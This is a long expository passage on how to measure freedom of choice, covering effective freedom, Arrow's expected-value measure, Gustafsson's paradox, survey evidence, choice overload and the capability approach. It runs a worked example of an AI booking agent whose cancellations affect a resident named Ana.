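The attribute measure avoids the contradictions because it doesn't start from distances between pairs of options. Van Hees takes his results as support for such alternatives, so they count against only one way of building diversity into a freedom ranking. He assumes for the sake of argument that diversity affects how free someone is, and acknowledges that Ian Carter disputes this. Carter (2004) suggests that separating freedom from freedom of choice may help settle whether the similarity of options matters.

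### Who decides what is similar

Bossert and colleagues base similarity on objective judgement or social norms rather than any one person's opinion. To decide whether two political parties are similar, for instance, one would compare their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence. This suits a booking agent that knows little about the people it affects, but someone still has to choose the points of comparison. An agent that worked from the centre's timetable might treat Spanish and choir as similar because both take place in a classroom on Tuesday evenings.

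A list of attributes makes these choices visible and allows substitution to be one-way. In Nehring and Puppe's measure, the difference of x from y is the weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks, which need not equal the difference of y from x. If two pools are alike except that only one has a hoist for wheelchair users, and "has a hoist" carries weight, the pool with the hoist can replace the other without loss, but the other cannot replace it.

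One could instead ask what people would accept in place of the option they lost. Ana's table supports the grouping used so far. As a language learner, she values the three language courses at 10, 9 and 8 and choir at 4, and as a swimmer or a singer she is indifferent between the languages. But for a neighbour who wants to talk to his grandmother in Naples, Spanish is no substitute for Italian. A measure that groups the languages by subject would show no loss of variety for him under plan 1, even though the plan removes the only course he wants.

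Asking what people would accept brings preferences back into a measure that was meant to avoid them. It also addresses a weakness of all the measures of variety, that an option can earn credit for being different even if it is dreadful. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe a set that is larger and more diverse than another, though every option in it is worse than something in the smaller set. They propose measuring diversity and value together, and they give no credit for an option that is no better than an existing one in any respect. On Foster's account, variety can matter even if one cares only about getting a good option. If the preferences a person might turn out to have are much alike, one very good option may be enough, but if they differ widely, she may need several different ones.

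## Value when preferences are uncertain: effective freedom

Suppose the booking agent finds out that Ana is a language learner and will stay one. She values Spanish at 10, more than anything else at the centre, so she will take it if it runs. All three plans keep Spanish, so none of them makes her worse off. By the same reasoning, a plan that cancelled every other activity in the building wouldn't make her worse off either.

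### One known preference

This reasoning values a set by its best member. With u(x) for the utility of option x, the *best-option value* of a set A is

V(A) = the largest u(x) among the options x in A,

and A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). Economists call V indirect utility. As Sen points out, standard consumer theory treats a shopper as exactly as well off as before if everything except the bundle she would have bought becomes unavailable.

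Foster derives this rule by modifying the axioms behind the counting theorem. He replaces the no-choice axiom with a requirement that single-option sets rank as the person ranks the options, so {Spanish} ranks above {swimming} for a language learner. He keeps the weaker expansion condition and the form of independence that covers only adding options. He also adds an axiom called *composition*, which says that if A offers at least as much freedom as B and at least as much as D, it offers at least as much as their union. Counting violates composition because {Spanish} ties with {swimming} and with {choir} but ranks below {swimming, choir}.

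Under these axioms, every set ties with its own best option. Spanish alone ranks at least as high as each of the other activities, so by composition it ranks at least as high as the whole programme. The programme also ranks at least as high as Spanish alone, because adding options never reduces freedom, so the two tie. Any two sets therefore rank in the same order as their best options.

Suppes, in *Maximizing freedom of decision*, objects that ranking sets by the expected utility of the best decision in them abandons the concept of freedom. Foster is more sympathetic to best-option value. He thinks it is an economist's natural starting point, since a person with a fixed preference can take only one option. He thinks anyone who wants to credit the other options must explain how they could be worth something to a person who will never choose them.

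### Comparing second and third choices

In 1991, Sen proposed a ranking that also gives some credit to options other than the best one. Foster restates it as a comparison of two sets, A and B, each sorted from best to worst. A ranks at least as high as B if A's best option is at least as good as B's best, A's second-best is at least as good as B's second-best, and so on through all of B's options. If A has fewer options than B, it does not rank at least as high as B.

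If Ana is a language learner, her sorted utilities are 10, 4, 2 under plan 1; 10, 9, 8, 4 under plan 2; and 10, 9, 8, 2 under plan 3. Sen's ranking puts plan 2 first, then plan 3, then plan 1, although the best option is worth 10 in all three. If she is a swimmer, the lists are 10, 5, 3 under plan 1 and 10, 3, 3, 3 under plan 3. Plan 1 has the better second choice but no fourth choice, so the two plans are unranked. Foster reports that when a person strictly ranks five options, about 15% of comparisons between sets leave the two sets unranked.

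Adding any option, even a terrible one, raises a set in this ranking because it lengthens the list. Foster considers such measures ad hoc until someone explains why a person with a known preference should care about her fourth choice.

### Not knowing what one will want

One explanation is that Ana doesn't yet know which of her three preferences she will have. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose an option set and later pick one option from it. Such a person may strictly prefer the union of two sets to either set alone, which could never happen if she ranked sets by their best option under a single preference.

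Kreps proved that a person who ranks sets in this way behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes, provided that her ranking meets two conditions. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, state them as follows:

- A set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it.
- If adding an option improves a set, then adding it to any smaller set inside that one is also an improvement.

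The proof constructs the tastes from the ranking. For each set A, it defines a taste in which the liked options are exactly those that would improve A if added. All other options, including A's own members, are disliked. A larger set then ranks above a smaller set inside it exactly when, under at least one of these tastes, the larger set contains a liked option and the smaller one does not.

Real tastes are finer than a division of the world into liked and disliked, and Kreps's conditions don't identify a unique list of possible tastes. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* obtains an essentially unique list, but only by having the person compare a richer collection of menus. Kreps's theorem therefore shows that uncertainty about tastes can explain a preference for keeping options open, but not which tastes a particular person expects to have.

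### Effective freedom

Foster starts from the preferences instead of inferring them. In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), which he first presented in 1993, he assumes a list of preferences that a person may turn out to have. She compares option sets before she knows which one it will be, then finds out, and then takes the best option in her set. With V₁ for the best-option value under her first possible preference, V₂ for the second, and so on, the rule of *effective freedom* is:

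A offers at least as much effective freedom as B if and only if Vⱼ(A) ≥ Vⱼ(B) for every preference j on the list.

A offers strictly more if, in addition, it does better under at least one preference. The best values that each plan leaves Ana are:

| Ana's preference, if she turns out to be a | No booking | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language learner | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| swimmer | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
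| singer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Plan 1 doesn't reduce her effective freedom, and it is better than both other plans. Plans 2 and 3 can't be ranked against each other, because plan 3 is better for a swimmer and plan 2 is better for a singer.

The rule can rank two sets even when the possible preferences disagree about every pair of options. In Foster's example, Kamala is choosing among four Bollywood films. On some nights her utility from a film is the number of dance scenes minus the number of fight scenes, and on other nights it is the reverse. She ranks the films w, x, y, z on dance nights and z, y, x, w on fight nights. The set {w, z} offers more effective freedom than {x, y} because it contains the best film for either mood. Adding y to {w, z} would not increase her effective freedom, because she would never choose y.

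That last result depends on Kamala knowing her mood before she picks the film. Suppose she has to book in advance. Foster gives film w a utility of 5 on dance nights and −5 on fight nights, film z −3 and 3, and film y 0 on both. A cautious person who judges each film by its worst outcome would now book y, so a set that includes y is better than one that doesn't. In 2002, Sen proposed a stricter ranking for situations like this, in which A ranks at least as high as B only if some single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every preference. This ranking leaves far more pairs unranked, including {w, z} and {x, y}.

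The same change of timing affects Ana. If she must sign up for the term before she knows what she wants, choir is her safest activity, because she values it at 4 or more under all three possible preferences, while every other activity could be worth only 2 to her. By that cautious standard, only plan 3 harms her. The booking agent would need to know the centre's enrolment deadline as well as Ana's tastes.

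Effective freedom also doesn't depend on how a person comes to have one preference rather than another. Foster notes that nature, the person herself or her mother might determine the preference, and that which of them does may matter a good deal to the process aspect of freedom. If the booking agent talked Ana into becoming a swimmer and then cancelled choir, the best-option value under her remaining preference would still be 10.

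### From one preference to all of them

Effective freedom can rank fewer pairs of sets as the list of possible preferences grows. If the list has only one preference, effective freedom is the same as best-option value and ranks every pair. If the list has every logically possible preference, set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B only if A contains everything in B. This is because if B contains an option that A lacks, some preference on the list puts that option first, and B does better under that preference.

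Ben's case is close to this second extreme, because the booking agent knows nothing about his preferences. Plan 1 ranks above the other two because it keeps both of his activities. Plans 2 and 3 are unranked relative to each other.

Between the extremes, partial agreement among the preferences can be enough to rank two sets. Counting options ranks a set of three excellent options and a set of three dreadful ones equally. Foster points out that effective freedom ranks the excellent set strictly higher if every preference on the list puts each excellent option above each dreadful one, even if the preferences disagree about everything else.

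Foster also gives a way to rank the remaining pairs. He scores each set A by counting the options, inside or outside A, that A can match under every preference on the list. Plan 1 scores five for Ana because, although it cancels Italian and Portuguese, Spanish is at least as good as either under all three of her preferences. Plan 2 scores four because it cannot match swimming if she is a swimmer, and plan 3 scores four because it cannot match choir if she is a singer. Best-option value and option counting are both special cases of this method. When a person's preference is fully known, the list contains only that preference, and the score ranks sets by best-option value. When nothing is known about it, the list contains all possible preferences, so a set can match only its own members and its score is the number of options it contains.

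### Arrow's average

The economist Kenneth Arrow was not satisfied with a ranking that leaves gaps. In a paper of 1995, which Foster discusses, he argued that a usable concept of freedom must rank every pair of sets. He therefore gave each possible preference j a probability pⱼ and measured the freedom of a set by its expected best-option value:

U(A) = p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + … + pₘVₘ(A), for m possible preferences.

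If Ana's three preferences are equally likely, plan 1 scores 10, plan 3 about 8.67 and plan 2 about 8.33. If there is a 60% chance that she is a singer and a 20% chance of each of the others, plan 1 still scores 10, but plan 2 rises to 9 and plan 3 falls to 7.6. Plans 2 and 3 switch places because plan 2 loses 5 points if she is a swimmer and plan 3 loses 4 if she is a singer. Plan 2 therefore scores higher than plan 3 exactly when she is more than 1.25 times as likely to be a singer as a swimmer.

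AI researchers have arrived at similar tests. Under *non-obstruction*, an AI must not lower a person's attainable utility for any goal on a list. *Attainable utility preservation* adds up the changes in attainable utility across a list of goals.

Foster points out that one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when it scores at least as high on Arrow's measure whatever probabilities are assigned to the preferences. If the set did worse under some preference, making that preference certain would give it the lower score. Partial knowledge of the probabilities can be enough to compare two plans. If the centre knows only that Ana is at least twice as likely to be a singer as a swimmer, plan 2 scores at least as high as plan 3.

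Arrow's measure can also reproduce the counting rule. Suppose that all logically possible preferences are equally likely, and that the utility of an option under each preference is the number of options it equals or beats, including itself. Sets of the same size then score the same, because nothing distinguishes one option from another, and an extra option always raises the score. With five options and no ties in preferences, a set of k options scores 6k/(k + 1). The set of three activities that plan 1 leaves scores 4.5, and the set of four that plan 2 or 3 leaves scores 4.8. This ranks the sets in the same order as counting, although each further option adds less than the last. Foster takes this derivation as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are, since hardly anyone is equally likely to have every conceivable preference.

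Arrow's measure ranks every pair of option sets, which leads it to violate composition. If Kamala's two moods are equally likely, {w}, {y} and {z} each score 0, but {w, z} scores 4. So {y} is as good as {w} and as good as {z}, but much worse than {w, z}. Effective freedom avoids this violation by leaving the three films unranked when each is the only option.

The measure also relies on comparing utilities across preferences. If being able to do what she loves matters twice as much to Ana the singer as to Ana the swimmer, the singer's utilities should be doubled. Ana then loses 8 under plan 3 if she is a singer, and if both preferences are equally likely, plan 2 does better. The doubling doesn't change effective freedom, which compares utilities only within a row. Ahn and Sarver (2013) show that both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities can be identified, but only by combining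 a person's choices between menus with her later choices from them. A booking agent that meets Ana once has no record of either kind of choice.

An agent without probabilities could assume the worst. Gorno and Natenzon's *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* shows that if a utility for menus never falls as a menu grows, it can be represented as the outlook of someone extremely pessimistic about her own future tastes. If each plan's score is the lowest figure in its column of Ana's table, plan 1 scores 10, plan 3 scores 6 and plan 2 scores 5. This method still requires comparable utilities, and one unlikely preference can determine the result. Arrow returned to the subject in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), where he "mildly" supports his interpretation of freedom as flexibility.

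### Which preferences belong on the list

Plan 1 has looked harmless because no preference in Ana's table puts Italian or Portuguese first. Suppose she might also turn out to be an Italian learner, who values Spanish at 6, Italian at 10, Portuguese at 6, swimming at 2 and choir at 4. Plan 1 would then lower the value of her best option by 4, from Italian at 10 to Spanish at 6. Plans 2 and 3 keep Italian, so she would lose nothing under them as an Italian learner. Effective freedom can no longer rank any of the three plans against the others. If all four preferences are equally likely, Arrow's measure gives plans 1 and 3 a score of 9 each and plan 2 a score of 8.75.

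Adding one row takes away plan 1's advantage, so somebody has to decide whether that row belongs in the table. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, mention several ways to choose the list of preferences. It could contain the different points of view from which one person sees her options, the preferences of everyone in her society, or all the preferences that a reasonable person might have. Pattanaik and Xu (1998) develop the last of these in *On Preference and Freedom*. If the booking agent uses the preferences of everyone in the neighbourhood, one resident who wants to speak Italian is enough to make plan 1 a loss for Ana.

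Nehring and Puppe distinguish *probable* preferences from *possible* ones. A preference may belong on the list used to assess a person's freedom because it is legitimate or plausible, even if she is certain she won't have it. They add that if two preferences are on the list, including any compromise between them seems natural when the list represents reasonable preferences, but less natural when it represents preferences she may actually come to have. For example, someone who is sure to have either a swimmer's preferences or a singer's may have no chance of having preferences in between.

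A short list of possible preferences lets an AI agent compare more plans, but the agent will treat some real losses as harmless. Asking people what they expect to want doesn't remove this risk, because Ahn and Sarver allow for people who completely overlook a taste they later turn out to have. With a very long list, cancelling almost any option counts as a loss, and the agent can seldom tell which of two cancellations is worse.

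### Essential options

A list of preferences also determines which options in a set are essential in Ryan's sense, meaning that losing one reduces freedom. Under effective freedom, an option is essential only if it is the single best option in the set for at least one preference on the list. With Ana's original three preferences, Spanish, swimming and choir are essential, but Italian and Portuguese are not. Adding the Italian learner's preference makes Italian essential too.

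An inessential option can become essential when other options disappear. If the centre cancels Spanish, Italian becomes the best course for Ana the language learner, so it is essential even without the Italian learner. But an option that is essential in one set stays essential in every subset that contains it.

Puppe and Xu use essential options to rank any two sets, A and B. They pool the options in both sets, find which are essential in the pool, and rank A at least as high as B if A contains at least as many of these as B. With three preferences, this gives three essential options for plan 1 and two each for plans 2 and 3. With four preferences, it gives three for each plan.

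This rule ranks every pair without probabilities or comparable utilities, but its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose residents might want to learn Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, or to swim, or to sing, and a private tutor teaches all three languages better than the language courses do. The three courses beat swimming and choir by three essential options to two, swimming and choir beat the tutor by two to one, and the tutor beats the three courses by one to none, because nobody would take a course if the tutor were available. Whichever of these sets an agent left the residents, the rule would rank another one higher. Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such inconsistencies only under very restrictive conditions, and they suggest that a satisfactory ranking needs more information.

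### Preferences that adapt to what is available

All these measures can miss a loss of options if the loss itself changes the person's preferences. Suppose the booking agent carries out plan 3, and Ana, with no choir to join, decides that singing was never for her. A table of her preferences drawn up after that will have no row for a singer, and plan 3 will appear to have caused her no loss. Costella calls this the challenge from adaptive preferences, where a person downgrades her favourite option because she can no longer have it. Costella's example is the would-be doctor who came to prefer farming after the ban on medical education.

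One proposed remedy is to use only reasonable preferences and exclude adapted ones as unreasonable. Costella finds difficulties with two versions of this remedy. In the first, a theorist specifies which preferences are reasonable, but others will dispute the list. The second, proposed by the philosopher Constanze Binder, derives reasonable preferences from the person's own deeper values. The person must then know how each of those values ranks her options, and an outsider must find this out.

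Costella's own answer keeps the person's actual preferences but asks something different of them. Choosing lets people express what they care about, and for that they need other options to turn down. An option that a person would not choose adds to this *self-expressive value* if it meets three conditions in relation to her best option:

- She can compare the two.
- She isn't indifferent between them. If she would happily toss a coin, choosing one says nothing about her.
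- It isn't worse in every respect that matters to her.

The would-be doctor may now prefer farming, but according to the accounts of adaptive preferences that Costella reviews, he has only changed how much weight he gives his various concerns, or perhaps only claims to have changed his mind. Some of those concerns still favour medicine, so he had two options that counted before the ban and has only one now, whether we use his old preferences or his new ones. Similarly, choir would still count for Ana if she now prefers swimming but still thinks choir is the better way to make friends.

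Applying the third condition requires some knowledge of a person's concerns as well as her preferences, but not a full account of her values. The condition fails in some of the most serious cases, where society has shaped a person's concerns so that an option seems worse to her in every respect. Costella's example is a woman in a conservative society who sees a miniskirt this way compared with a long, prudish dress. On this measure, banning miniskirts would not reduce her self-expression, although Costella accepts that being able to wear one may still contribute to her freedom.

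## Do options that nobody would choose have value?

Costella assigns value to some options a person would turn down, but best-option value and effective freedom assign none to an option she would never take. On those two measures, freedom of choice has *instrumental* value, as a means to a better result. Freedom has *intrinsic* value if it is worth having for its own sake, even when a person would pick the same thing from a smaller set.

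### A survey in ten countries

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people attach intrinsic value to freedom. In March 2021 they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who each need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover. Each man can use only the hospitals in his insurance plan. All the hospitals offer equally good surgery, but they differ in staff quality and comfort, each rated from 1% to 100%.

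Respondents compared 15 pairs of plans, none with more than three hospitals. For each pair they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. The question about the best hospital separates the value of a better option from the value of having more options. Suppose a respondent thinks plan A offers more freedom than plan B, but B's best hospital is at least as good as A's. If she still rates A as the better plan, her reason can't be access to a better hospital, so Ferreira and colleagues take her answer as a sign that she values freedom intrinsically.

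On average, respondents could give such an answer in about 7 of the 15 comparisons, and they gave it 48% of the time. Of those who had at least one opportunity, 85% gave it at least once and 58% at least three times. Usually they thought the two plans' best hospitals were equally good. When they thought the less free plan had the better top hospital, they still preferred the freer plan 27% of the time.

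Seven of the comparisons added one hospital to an existing plan. The table gives the answers for five of them, with each hospital's staff rating first and then its comfort rating:

| Existing plan | Added hospital | Larger plan gives more freedom | Larger plan is better | Equally good | Smaller plan is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 75) | (71, 89) | 78.6% | 60.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (68, 88) | 66.9% | 40.7% | 44.8% | 14.5% |
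| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (60, 60) | 63.9% | 35.6% | 45.7% | 18.8% |
| (70, 90), (71, 89) | (20, 30) | 55.2% | 24.6% | 47.7% | 27.6% |
| (80, 75), (95, 95) | (71, 89) | 67.6% | 25.2% | 64.3% | 10.5% |

The second row is closest to Ana's position under plan 1. Italian is never better for her than Spanish, and slightly worse if she is a language learner. If people judged activities as they judged these hospitals, about two-thirds would say cancelling Italian reduced her freedom, and 41% would say it left her with a worse programme.

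A quarter of respondents thought that even the dreadful hospital in the fourth row made the plan better. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because when each plan had a single hospital and one was plainly worse, only 2.5% preferred the plan with the worse one. Slightly more respondents (28%) thought the dreadful hospital made the plan worse, perhaps because they feared a patient might choose it by mistake.

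### The rules people follow

Ferreira and colleagues also compared each person's answers with 23 rules from the economic literature and found the closest match, allowing for some random answers. On the freedom question, 38% of respondents followed the counting rule, and similar rules that put size first brought the total to 68%. Another 11% followed best-option value or one of its variants, and 3% followed rules that use several reasonable preferences, such as effective freedom.

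When asked which plan was better overall, only 16% of people followed a rule that put the number of options first, while 37% followed best-option value or a variant and 16% followed a rule with several preferences. These rules fit the answers less well, with people answering as if at random in about 30% of comparisons, compared with 21% when the question was about freedom. Most people therefore use "freedom of choice" in much the same sense as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, but few think that the number of options determines how good a set is.

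Respondents were divided on the no-choice axiom. When each man had only one hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 55% said the men were equally free and 42% said the man with the better hospital was freer. Similarity made little difference: 73% said a plan offered more freedom after a hospital much like the others was added, and 75% said so when the added hospital was dissimilar. But these hospitals differed only in their ratings, a much smaller difference than that between a train and a car.

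The results were fairly stable across countries. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, the share using size-based rules for freedom ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. For overall value, best-option rules were the most common of the three main families in every country, with shares ranging from 32% in China to 42% in Japan. The average number of answers that gave freedom intrinsic value ranged from 2.89 in France to 3.98 in Turkey.

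### A moral view or a taste

Some respondents may have had practical reasons for preferring a longer list. Flexibility helps a patient who doesn't yet know his preferences, but it can't explain why he would value a hospital that is worse in both respects than one he already has. A second hospital might also be closer to home. Ferreira and colleagues think few people would want the hospital rated (20, 30) for that reason, though someone could still want it as a fallback if the others were full.

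It is harder to tell what kind of judgement the respondents were making, because they could have given the same answer for different reasons. One might believe that patients ought to have choices, another might enjoy having choices, and a third might guess that Mr Green would enjoy having them. Ferreira and colleagues interpret the answers as policy preferences, meaning what an uninvolved person would want for others. A moral view about what people are owed would apply to Ana whether or not she likes having options, but a taste for options would matter in her case only if she shared it.

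Nobody in the survey had anything at stake, and people may choose differently for themselves. In a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, which Ferreira and colleagues discuss, participants valued a menu less than its best item alone. The survey also always asked about freedom before asking which plan was better, which may have made people think about freedom when they chose. Ana's case also differs from the survey's because she would lose a course she used to have, while neither man lost a hospital.

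### Gustafsson's paradox

In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2019) argues that the widely held belief that freedom of choice has intrinsic value is inconsistent. He calls a preference rationally *required* if anyone who lacks it is irrational, and rationally *permitted* if a rational person may have it. He sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice has intrinsic value. In the list, "better" means "offering intrinsically better freedom of choice".

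- **Value of rational diversity:** if one may rationally prefer x to y and may also rationally prefer y to x, then {x, y} is better than {x}.
- **Insignificance of dominated options:** adding options to a set doesn't make it better if the set already contains something that every rational person must prefer to all of them.
- **Harmlessness of expansions:** a set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it.
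- **Parity of no-choice situations:** no set with a single option is better than another set with a single option.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

A sixth condition says that suitable options exist. In Gustafsson's example, a person may buy insurance, skip it or get it free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy or skip, but all of them must prefer free insurance to either. The contradiction follows in four steps:

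1. Adding "buy" and "skip" to {free} doesn't make it better, because free insurance dominates both, and doesn't make it worse, because expansions are harmless. So {free} and {buy, skip, free} are equally good.
2. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, because expansions are harmless.
3. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, by the value of rational diversity.
4. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. But each has a single option, so parity rules this out.

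Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has only instrumental value. He rejects the value of rational diversity, the only condition that implies that some option sets differ in intrinsic value.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proved a similar theorem in 1982, which also treats all single-option sets as equal. In their version, adding an option makes a set better if, and only if, a rational person could prefer it to everything already there. Their example is a prisoner whose cell is no longer locked, but whose guards will shoot him if he leaves. Adding "stay" to {be shot} makes that set better, while adding "be shot" to {stay} doesn't. So {stay} is better than {be shot}, which contradicts the assumption that the two are equal because neither offers a choice. Gustafsson thinks a defender of intrinsic value can easily escape this version by denying that a choice made on pain of death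 is valuable freedom. In his own theorem, a choice has to add value only when rational people could choose either option.

Jones and Sugden thought that people confuse two values: how many reasonable preferences a set can satisfy, and whether it requires a significant choice. Free insurance satisfies every reasonable preference but leaves nothing difficult to decide. They did not conclude that freedom lacks intrinsic value. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns for an overall value that combines the two. His reply assumes that this overall value meets all his conditions, which is doubtful because neither of the two values does. The first ranks {free} above {buy}, which violates parity, and the second falls when free insurance is added to {buy, skip}, which violates the harmlessness of expansions.

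### Which condition to drop

Two measures from earlier sections avoid the contradiction, if we read them as measures of intrinsic value. The counting rule violates the insignificance of dominated options. Effective freedom violates parity if its list includes every rationally permitted preference, because {free} is better than {buy} under all of them.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends the first approach. He thinks it is good in itself to shape what happens, and that a person who chooses from ten options shapes more than a person with only one, because she also rejects the other nine. Gustafsson responds with the example of an employee whose boss lets her take any lower salary she likes. She can now refuse countless pay cuts, but it is hard to see any value in that. Hurka can reply that the value is small, but he still has to explain why there is any.

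Sen gives a reason to reject parity. He compares ordering someone to read *Cymbeline*, which they would have chosen anyway, with ordering them to read a film star's reminiscences, which they would not have chosen. Both orders reduce freedom, but he thinks it absurd to call the reader equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson replies that Sen is talking about the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which is broader than freedom of choice. The broader freedom may be what matters when measuring what an AI agent takes from other people, so dropping parity would do little harm.

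The other ways to avoid the problem look weaker. One is to say that free insurance makes the choice trivial and so less valuable, but then giving people a good extra option would damage their freedom. Another is to deny that reason ever requires a preference, but then the second car in Sen's example, identical to the first except for a defective gearbox, might count as a valuable addition.

Only rejecting the insignificance of dominated options gives value to options that *no* rational person would choose; dropping parity does not. Many options that a particular person would never choose are different, because some other reasonable person would choose them. If Ana is certain to remain a language learner, swimming is one of these options for her, and one can value her access to it without valuing the freedom to take a pay cut.

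### When more options make people worse off

Research on *choice overload* suggests that extra options can be harmful. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, a shop offered tastings of either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of the customers who saw the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one.

Later experiments often failed to find this overload effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations toward overload, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so the larger sets made almost no difference. Individual results varied widely. People with clear prior preferences or expertise did better with more options, and published studies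 were somewhat more likely than unpublished ones to report overload.

An average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, found that choice overload varies substantially with the outcome measured and with four conditions. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, describe these conditions as whether people want to buy or only browse, how unsure they are of their preferences, how difficult the task is (because of time pressure, for example), and how complex the options are. They argue that satisfaction first rises and then falls as a set grows, and that the size at which it peaks depends on the circumstances. If satisfaction peaks at 10 jams for a novice and at 30 for an expert, then in an experiment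 comparing 6 jams with 24, the novice could be less satisfied with the larger set and the expert more satisfied.

Outside the laboratory, too little choice may be the more common problem. *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations* (Reutskaja and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 7,436 people about six kinds of choice. In most countries and for most kinds of choice, people usually had fewer options than they wanted, and this was more strongly related to dissatisfaction than having too many. *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales* (Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López, 2022) estimates that offering 10% more products increases net benefit by about 0.8% on average. But *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, a study of a food-delivery platform, found that a growing selection attracted new customers but made people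 order less often. Menu length also matters to designers of agents meant to increase human power, since such an agent might decide how many options to offer.

### Cancelling what few people use

Suppose the centre's records show that nobody took Portuguese last term. The booking agent can infer that few people are likely to want the course, but not that no reasonable person would. On Gustafsson's conditions, cancelling it would remove nothing of value if it merely duplicated another course at a higher price. But the agent can't tell from the empty register whether that is the case or whether someone might reasonably prefer the course.

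Choice overload is a weak reason for the agent to cancel any of the centre's five activities, because five is fewer than even the average small set in the experiments. If the programme were much longer, the agent could sort the activities into categories, which would make choosing easier without removing anything from anyone's option set. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra options lowered satisfaction only when the experimenters had not sorted them into categories.

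If unused options have intrinsic value, that value could add up across a neighbourhood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent cancels a course open to 100 residents. Only two would ever have taken it, and each of them loses 5 units of utility, for a total of 10. If every resident also loses a small amount v from having one option fewer, that adds 100v, which is more than 10 if v exceeds 0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of v. Ferreira and colleagues asked which plan was better, but not by how much.

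A designer could still work out how large v would have to be to change a decision. If Ana's three preferences are equally likely, plan 1 does not reduce the expected value of her best option, while plan 2 reduces it by about 1.67 and plan 3 by about 1.33. Counting a further loss of v for each lost activity adds 2v to the harm from plan 1 and v to the harm from each of the others. So plan 1 remains the least harmful to her unless v, the value of an activity she would never choose, is more than 1.33, which is over an eighth of the value of her favourite.

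## Measuring what people are able to do and be: the capability approach

All the measures so far start from a list of the activities Ana can choose. The booking agent only has the centre's programme, which may include activities she can't do. Suppose swimming finishes after the last bus home and she has no car. Then swimming was never in her option set, so cancelling it doesn't remove any of her options.

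This makes Plan 2, which cancels only swimming, harmless to Ana. It also makes Plan 3, which cancels choir, worse than before, because if she turns out to be a singer, her best remaining option is a language course worth 2 instead of swimming, worth 6.

The *capability approach* judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. Sen began developing it in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has built her own version.

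### From resources to real options

A *functioning* is something a person does or is. *Financial capability, health and disability* lists travelling, washing and reading among the doings, and being educated, healthy or isolated among the beings. A *capability* is a functioning that someone has a real possibility of achieving. Spending the day watching steam trains is a capability for the many people who could do it, but a functioning only for the few who do.

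A *capability set* contains combinations of functionings rather than single functionings, because choosing one can rule out another. In an example from the same paper, someone could buy a Lamborghini only by selling their house, so their set has a combination with the house and another with the car, but none with both. If Ana had time for two activities a week, moving choir to the same evening as Spanish would remove the combination of choir and Spanish from her set, even though both would still run.

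Two people with the same resources can have different capability sets because their *conversion factors* differ. These factors determine what a person can do with a resource. *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design* (Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs) follows the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in sorting them into personal, social and environmental factors. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives several examples. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but becomes less safe as she grows frail. Someone may lose the chance of a job because she can't afford the clothes her society expects for it. A free library is little use to people in the countryside if the roads are poor and no buses run.

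London and Heidari write a person's capability set, adapting Sen's notation, as

Q = all the results f(x; s, c) that she can get by choosing x from X and f from F.

Here X contains the bundles of resources a person can obtain, c describes her characteristics, s describes her society, and F contains the ways she could use her resources. She can choose x from X and f from F, but has to take c and s as given.

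An AI agent can therefore shrink someone's capability set without removing anything from a published list. Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair, the centre has no lift, and the agent books the only ground-floor classroom, so the Spanish class moves upstairs. A count of the activities on the programme would still give five, but Ana can no longer get to Spanish.

### What an observer cannot see

A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but most people would say the one who is fasting is better off because she could eat. Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, uses this comparison to explain why a measure of capability needs more than a record of what people achieve. Such a record leaves out the alternatives they turned down. An attendance register can show that Ana didn't join the choir last term, but not whether she preferred Spanish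 or had no childcare that evening.

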